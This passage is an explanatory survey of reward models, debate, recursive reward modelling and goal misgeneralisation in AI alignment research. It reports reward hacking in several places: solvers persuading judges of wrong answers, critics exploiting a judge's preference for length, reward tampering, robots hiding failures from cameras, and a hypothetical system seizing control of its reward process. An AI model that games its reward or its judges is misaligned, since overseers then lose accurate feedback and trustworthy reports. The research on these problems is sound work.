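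DeepSeek gave similar reasons in its January 2025 report on R1, a model trained to solve problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. It used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic because it had found that a model could learn to exploit a neural reward model during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the reward model took extra resources. For general requests, it still used reward models trained on preferences. Automatic checks also have loopholes, but developers can read the code and fix it.

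Many requests have no such check. No short program can decide, for example, whether a condolence letter is tactful. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' data, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. Researchers in 2026 therefore still use learned rewards for open-ended tasks. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a new training algorithm first with rewards that a program could verify, then with an 8-billion-parameter reward model on two sets of open-ended conversations.

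The comparisons that train a reward model no longer have to come from people. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, published in 2022, a language model compares two answers using a written list of principles, and its choices replace human labels about harmlessness. People still choose the principles. Labels produced this way are much cheaper and easier to revise, but the reward model also learns the labelling model's mistakes and any faults in the principles.

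Companies seldom publish the full mixture of rewards used to train a leading model. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI confirms that it combined many reward signals in 2025, but does not say how many came from reward models trained on comparisons.

### Comparing software agents' work

A software agent may read files, edit code and run tests for hundreds of steps before it submits a solution. A test suite then gives one result for the whole run. This reward is sparse, so an agent that found the bug but made a small mistake fixing it gets the same zero as one that never opened the right file.

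*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds comparisons between runs with the same test result. A language model judge reads two trajectories from the same programming task, including the actions and their outcomes. If both runs failed, it must choose the one that showed more useful bug-finding behaviour and came closer to success. A separate prompt for two successful runs instructs the judge to ignore verbosity, confidence and fluent style, always name a winner, and rate the preference as slight, clear or strong.

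Comparing whole trajectories again raises questions that did not arise with single answers. Two failed runs have the same return under the tests, so a judge who prefers one of them must be considering how good its decisions were or what it might have achieved next. That is closer to the regret and bootstrapped-return models than to the standard formula. The strength rating gives some information about the size of the preference, which a plain choice does not. But forcing the judge to pick a winner may create false distinctions between equally good runs, a problem that also affected the simulated oracle in *B-Pref*.

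*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests judges of long runs on pairs of trajectories from agents that use tools. Depending on the scenario, the better trajectory is the one that plans well, bases its claims on what the tools returned, recovers from errors or refuses a request appropriately. The researchers ran each task several times with different models, instructions and random settings, so most of the mistakes arose naturally. They left the number of examples per scenario uneven because producing more examples of rare scenarios, especially safety refusals, tended to create bad trajectories that a judge could recognise by superficial signs.

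### Reward models for many robots

Robotics researchers have in turn adopted ideas from language models. Christiano and colleagues trained a new reward model for each task. A general-purpose robot reward model instead receives a video and an instruction, such as "put the marker in the pen holder", and scores how well the robot is doing.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Successful demonstrations are easy to label if progress rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Failed attempts are much harder to label, because a robot may get halfway, drop the object and start again. Comparing attempts avoids having to assign a number to every frame of a failure.

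The program generates these comparisons without asking anyone to watch the videos, in three ways:

- It pairs a successful run with a failed or less complete run of the same task and marks the more successful one as better.
- It pairs runs of two different tasks and marks the one that matches the instruction as better.
- It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and marks the original as better.

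Robometer starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and learns jointly to predict progress, success and preferences between two videos. During training, both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a sign of quality. To supply rewards to a robot, it uses its progress and success predictions for a single video. The comparisons are used only during training, to improve those predictions.

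The researchers tested it on 976 new trajectories recorded at three institutions. Three of the six kinds of robot (counting human hands as one) had not appeared in the training data. The table shows the effect of adding comparisons and then failed runs:

| Training | Correlation of score with time, successful runs | Agreement with the true ranking of runs (Kendall's tau) | Average gap between success and failure |
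|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ability to rank runs doubles, but the first column hardly changes. A score that only rose with time would be perfect in that column, so the column is a poor test of whether a model can recognise failure. RoboReward, the best of the earlier models at ranking runs, had a tau of 0.50.

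A real robot arm then practised with Robometer's rewards. Its success rate on a simple task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the rewards. On a two-stage task, its success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so the exact differences are uncertain.

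A broader test found weaknesses that training results like these can hide. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods and tested 27 reward models and other evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Three sets of videos covered cases in which a robot showed the usual signs of success but failed: it moved convincingly without any effect, put an object in the wrong place, or completed a step and later undid it. A fourth set lacked the camera angle needed to judge the result.

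The best evaluators ranked whole runs well enough for developers to select good ones or filter out bad ones. Their scores within a run were less reliable, and matched how far the run had advanced more closely than whether the task's conditions held. Selecting runs only requires ranking them correctly, but a robot that trains on step-by-step scores can exploit errors in them. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment, CriticHack, in which training against a frozen reward model could increase both successful attempts and attempts that handled the wrong object.

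None of the 27 evaluators indicated when the view needed to judge the outcome was missing. Training a robot on their scores could therefore reward it for hiding a failure from the camera, as human comparisons did with OpenAI's simulated hand in 2017.

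## How much a learned reward can do for alignment

In AI safety research, alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Christiano and colleagues saw their method as a contribution to alignment. They thought recent concerns about misaligned AI stemmed from the difficulty of writing reward functions, and that communicating people's actual objectives to agents would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

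Three researchers who had worked on the method then helped turn it into a research agenda. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose to solve alignment by learning the user's intentions as a reward function, but stress that success is not guaranteed.

### The case for learning the reward

Leike and colleagues divide the alignment problem in two. A reward model learns what the user wants, and reinforcement learning trains an agent to achieve it.

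They support this division with a short proof. Let H be the set of all acceptable trajectories, including unfinished ones. If H is not empty, a suitable reward function exists. It rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its trajectory so far belongs to H. Any policy that maximises this reward will behave acceptably. In practice, a reward model must also be able to represent such a function, learn it from a feasible number of labels and score unfamiliar behaviour correctly.

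The agenda rests on two assumptions. The first is that machine learning can capture people's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and neural networks have learned other fuzzy concepts from labelled examples. The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In Go, for example, a person teaching by demonstration has to know which moves lead to a win, while a person judging outcomes only has to see who won. The learning algorithm then identifies which moves mattered, so the agent can become better than its teacher.

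Keeping the reward separate has practical advantages too. Engineers can train a better agent on the same reward model without collecting all the labels again. When behaviour goes wrong, they can check whether the reward model scored it wrongly or the agent failed to maximise the score. They can also examine the reward model, as Tien and colleagues did with the feeding robot, and add labels to correct it.

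These advantages have limits. McKinney and colleagues found that finished reward models often fail when used to train new agents. Labels can also correct a mistake only after someone has seen it, and Leike and colleagues note that some mistakes are too harmful to make even once. For example, a robot might injure a bystander, or an assistant might send an email it shouldn't have.

An agent could also interfere with the process that computes its reward, which Leike and colleagues call reward tampering. In the video game Super Mario World, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory set its own score. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this, so engineers would have to secure the software, the hardware and the labels.

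### Work that people cannot judge

The assumption that people can judge outcomes fails when the work is beyond the labeller. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues cite a study in which people missed over half the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. They argue that people would make systematic mistakes in judging superhuman systems, and that these mistakes would be very hard to model, so a program could not simply correct for them.

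Leike and colleagues' answer is recursive reward modelling. The user first trains an agent $A_1$ on a task they can judge alone. At each later step $k$, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user judge $A_k$'s work. Suppose the user wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every label would take far too long, so assistant agents summarise the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants with reward modelling too.

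An analogy with logic suggests why this could extend what people can supervise. Without help, the user can check a statement of the form "there is a solution x that passes my test". With an assistant, the form becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

One way to read this is that there is a piece of work x that survives every objection y, where φ is the user's verdict on x and y together. Adding more assistants adds more alternations of "there is" and "for every", which lets the formula express much harder problems. However, the user benefits only if the assistant finds the objections that matter.

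The assistants also have to cover every important aspect of the work. If none of them checks whether the plot makes sense, the writing agent has no incentive to write a coherent one. Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. If each level made 5% of the still-correct judgements wrong and no errors were corrected, 40% would be wrong after ten levels. Assistants trained to look for earlier mistakes might keep the figure much lower.

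Early experiments tested a single level of assistance. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. People found about 50% more flaws with this criticism, and it also helped them with summaries that other people had written to mislead them. Larger models gave more helpful criticism, even though their own summaries were harder to criticise. But the models could apparently detect some flaws they did not state, and this gap did not clearly shrink as models grew.

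*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code. Its LLM critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated "flawless", but they also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

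### Debate as a source of labels

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI system judges between them. Each side is meant to expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge would have missed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate improves human judgement in experiments that collected 507 human judgements. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single adviser argued for one answer, which is closer to ordinary human feedback, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so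 it ended only modestly above chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase from 51% to 58% on those questions was not statistically significant.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% with debate, but the fall was not significant at the usual threshold.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, a strong model proposes and defends an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. The table compares this with having no critic, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

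| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

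The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and the gain in the first row was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

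These experiments measured judgements without training a model on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a judge's votes as the training reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems as both solver and critic, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

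Without a critic, the solver learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The judge remained reliable for much longer with a critic. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers who have no answer key cannot tell when to stop training. However, the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic, so slower training may also have delayed the reward hacking.

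The critic also exploited the judge in preliminary runs. It wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, but these limits also restrict critics that need more space to explain a real error. The researchers consider their results encouraging, but expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless developers constrain the players.

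Carro and colleagues are more cautious and doubt that weaker AI judges can safely replace people in training. The two positions are compatible, since Kenton and colleagues carefully tuned their debate for a single kind of task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step checking for agents in real use. The debate experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could measure errors, but open-ended work has no such answers.

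### A correct reward and a different goal

Even if labellers judge everything correctly and the reward model has no errors, the agent may learn to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin.

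During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies skilfully, but it had learned to go right, so it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them for a goal other than the one its reward expressed. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can do more harm than an incompetent one.

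An inspector could find the fault in the feeding robot's reward model, but CoinRun's reward was correct, so inspecting it would have revealed nothing wrong. This weakens Leike and colleagues' claim that someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. They had anticipated part of this difficulty, which they called the "reward-result gap", meaning the difference between the reward supplied and the reward an agent appears to pursue.

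The way training works explains how the gap can arise. In a simple policy gradient method, each run changes the policy's weights θ in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t G_t \,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step t onwards. The return only determines how strongly training reinforces each action. The finished policy receives observations and produces actions, and need not contain any representation of the reward. In the training levels, going right and going to the coin earned the same return, so the reward gave training no reason to favour one over the other. The researcher Alex Turner is closely associated with the general argument, which is that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its aim. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who care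 more about food and love.

The argument does not rule out an agent that comes to pursue reward. Casper and colleagues mention a hypothetical system that learns to seek control of the process that administers its rewards. The argument also applies less directly to planners such as UBP2, which use the reward model to choose each sequence of actions.

More varied training can prevent some of these failures. Langosco and colleagues' agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them elsewhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that keeps learning on the altered levels without reward information, and reports that the resulting agent generalised to the right goal.

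Designers have to know which features of the training environment to vary, though. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training reward did not determine whether colour or shape mattered. Labellers could compare clips of the two choices, but only if someone thought to create a maze with both objects.

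### Preferences that fit no single reward

A reward function puts every outcome on one scale, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. Groups of people can violate this even when each person is consistent. Suppose labellers rank three ways for a robot to clear a table:

| Share of labellers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
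| 40% | Fast | Quiet | Careful |
| 20% | Quiet | Careful | Fast |
| 40% | Careful | Fast | Quiet |

In pairwise comparisons, 80% of the group prefer fast to quiet, 60% prefer quiet to careful, and 60% prefer careful to fast. These majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

If labellers compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula fits these answers best with rewards of about 0.27 for fast, 0 for careful and −0.27 for quiet. These rewards predict that 57% of labellers prefer fast to careful, but only 40% do. An agent trained on them will always be fast, although most labellers prefer careful to fast. More labels would not help, because no three rewards can reproduce the cycle of preferences.

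One person's preferences can also form a cycle. This can happen if they compare a robot's behaviours on position, speed and stability, and always choose the one that is better on two of the three.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, train on the preferences directly. Let M(z, z′) be the share of people who prefer z to z′, minus one half. The method looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

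$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi,\; z' \sim \pi'}\left[M(z, z')\right]$$

For the table-clearing robot, the solution is to be careful 60% of the time, fast 20% and quiet 20%. Labellers prefer this mixture to any given fixed style half the time on average, counting identical behaviour as a tie, so no alternative beats it.

Earlier methods of this kind dealt with tasks of limited length and did not guarantee that a policy based only on the current state would be good enough. Colaço Carr and colleagues compare policies by how often they take each action in each state over the long run. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, where the starting state has no long-run effect, they prove that a policy based only on the current state can be optimal. They also prove that finding one takes time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, as it does with ordinary rewards.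 They also tested a neural network version on 13 tasks too large for the exact method.

Removing the reward function does not settle disagreements fairly. In the earlier example, where labellers split 60 to 40 between a fast and a slow robot, their preferences form no cycle, so this method also chooses the fast robot every time. A developer who wants to serve both groups needs another rule for combining their preferences.

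Preferences also change with time and context, as Casper and colleagues note. Continued labelling can capture these changes if the program gives less weight to old answers, but somebody still has to decide whether a recent preference should replace an earlier one.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a perfect record of people's choices may be the wrong thing to optimise. Casper and colleagues point out that reward models learn what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them. In their example, a person always values action A at 1. The person values action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its merits in the rest and values it at 0. The person therefore chooses A in 60% of comparisons, so training favours A even though B's average value is 4.

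Marklund and Van Roy add that people build AI systems partly to make decisions they cannot make well themselves, so it is unreasonable to assume that labellers correctly foresee the consequences of their choices. They use a bootstrapped-return model to try to separate labellers' mistaken expectations from their goals. However, they assume that a reward function can express those goals, and they do not address whether the goals are good.

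It can also be unclear which of a person's answers counts as their preference. Many participants in Carro and colleagues' study changed their choice after reading a debate. The questions had correct answers, so the researchers could tell whether the change was an improvement. On a question of values, a developer may have no comparable standard for choosing between someone's first reaction and their considered view.

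Leike and colleagues deliberately leave aside questions such as whose preferences an agent should follow and when it should disobey. They argue that their approach can work with any ethical framework, given enough feedback. Developers can ask labellers to judge long-term benefit or apply written principles instead of saying what they like. The reward model then learns that standard as the labellers understand it, but the method doesn't determine which standard to use.

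### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), classing 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental. Developers could address a tractable problem by improving the method. A fundamental problem can be reduced, but fully overcoming it would require a method that no longer counts as RLHF. Casper and colleagues describe the distinction as soft and several cases as borderline.

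Research since 2023 allows a partial test of this division:

| Problem | Class and reason in the survey | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers see only part of what happened | Tractable: show them everything the agent observes | Lang and colleagues found ambiguities that more comparisons of the same kind cannot resolve |
| Reward models are hard to evaluate | Tractable: run thorough, expensive tests | Fluri and colleagues showed that a low test error can still allow a very bad policy |
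| People cannot judge difficult work | Fundamental: human ability is limited | Debate improved human judgements, but only to 58% accuracy |
| Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental: it always remains possible | Debate delayed it in mathematics, and the critic introduced a new way to exploit the judge |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental: a limit of alignment itself | Pairwise methods can represent cycles but still have to combine conflicting wishes |

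Better labelling alone still does not solve the problems classed as fundamental. Those classed as tractable look harder than the name suggests. Showing labellers everything is feasible for a two-second clip, but a software agent's run may contain hundreds of steps, and a person with access to all of them may still miss the one that matters.

The boundary also depends on what counts as the same method. Debate with a human judge still trains on human feedback, although the person judges arguments as well as answers. Debate could greatly reduce a supposedly fundamental problem without contradicting the survey, which allows for partial solutions.

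Casper and colleagues recommend combining safety measures that fail in different ways, so that one catches what another misses. Such measures are hard to find when the candidates have the same origins. McAleese and colleagues trained their critics with human feedback too, and Kenton and colleagues used the same network as solver and critic, so these critics may miss the same errors as the models they check.
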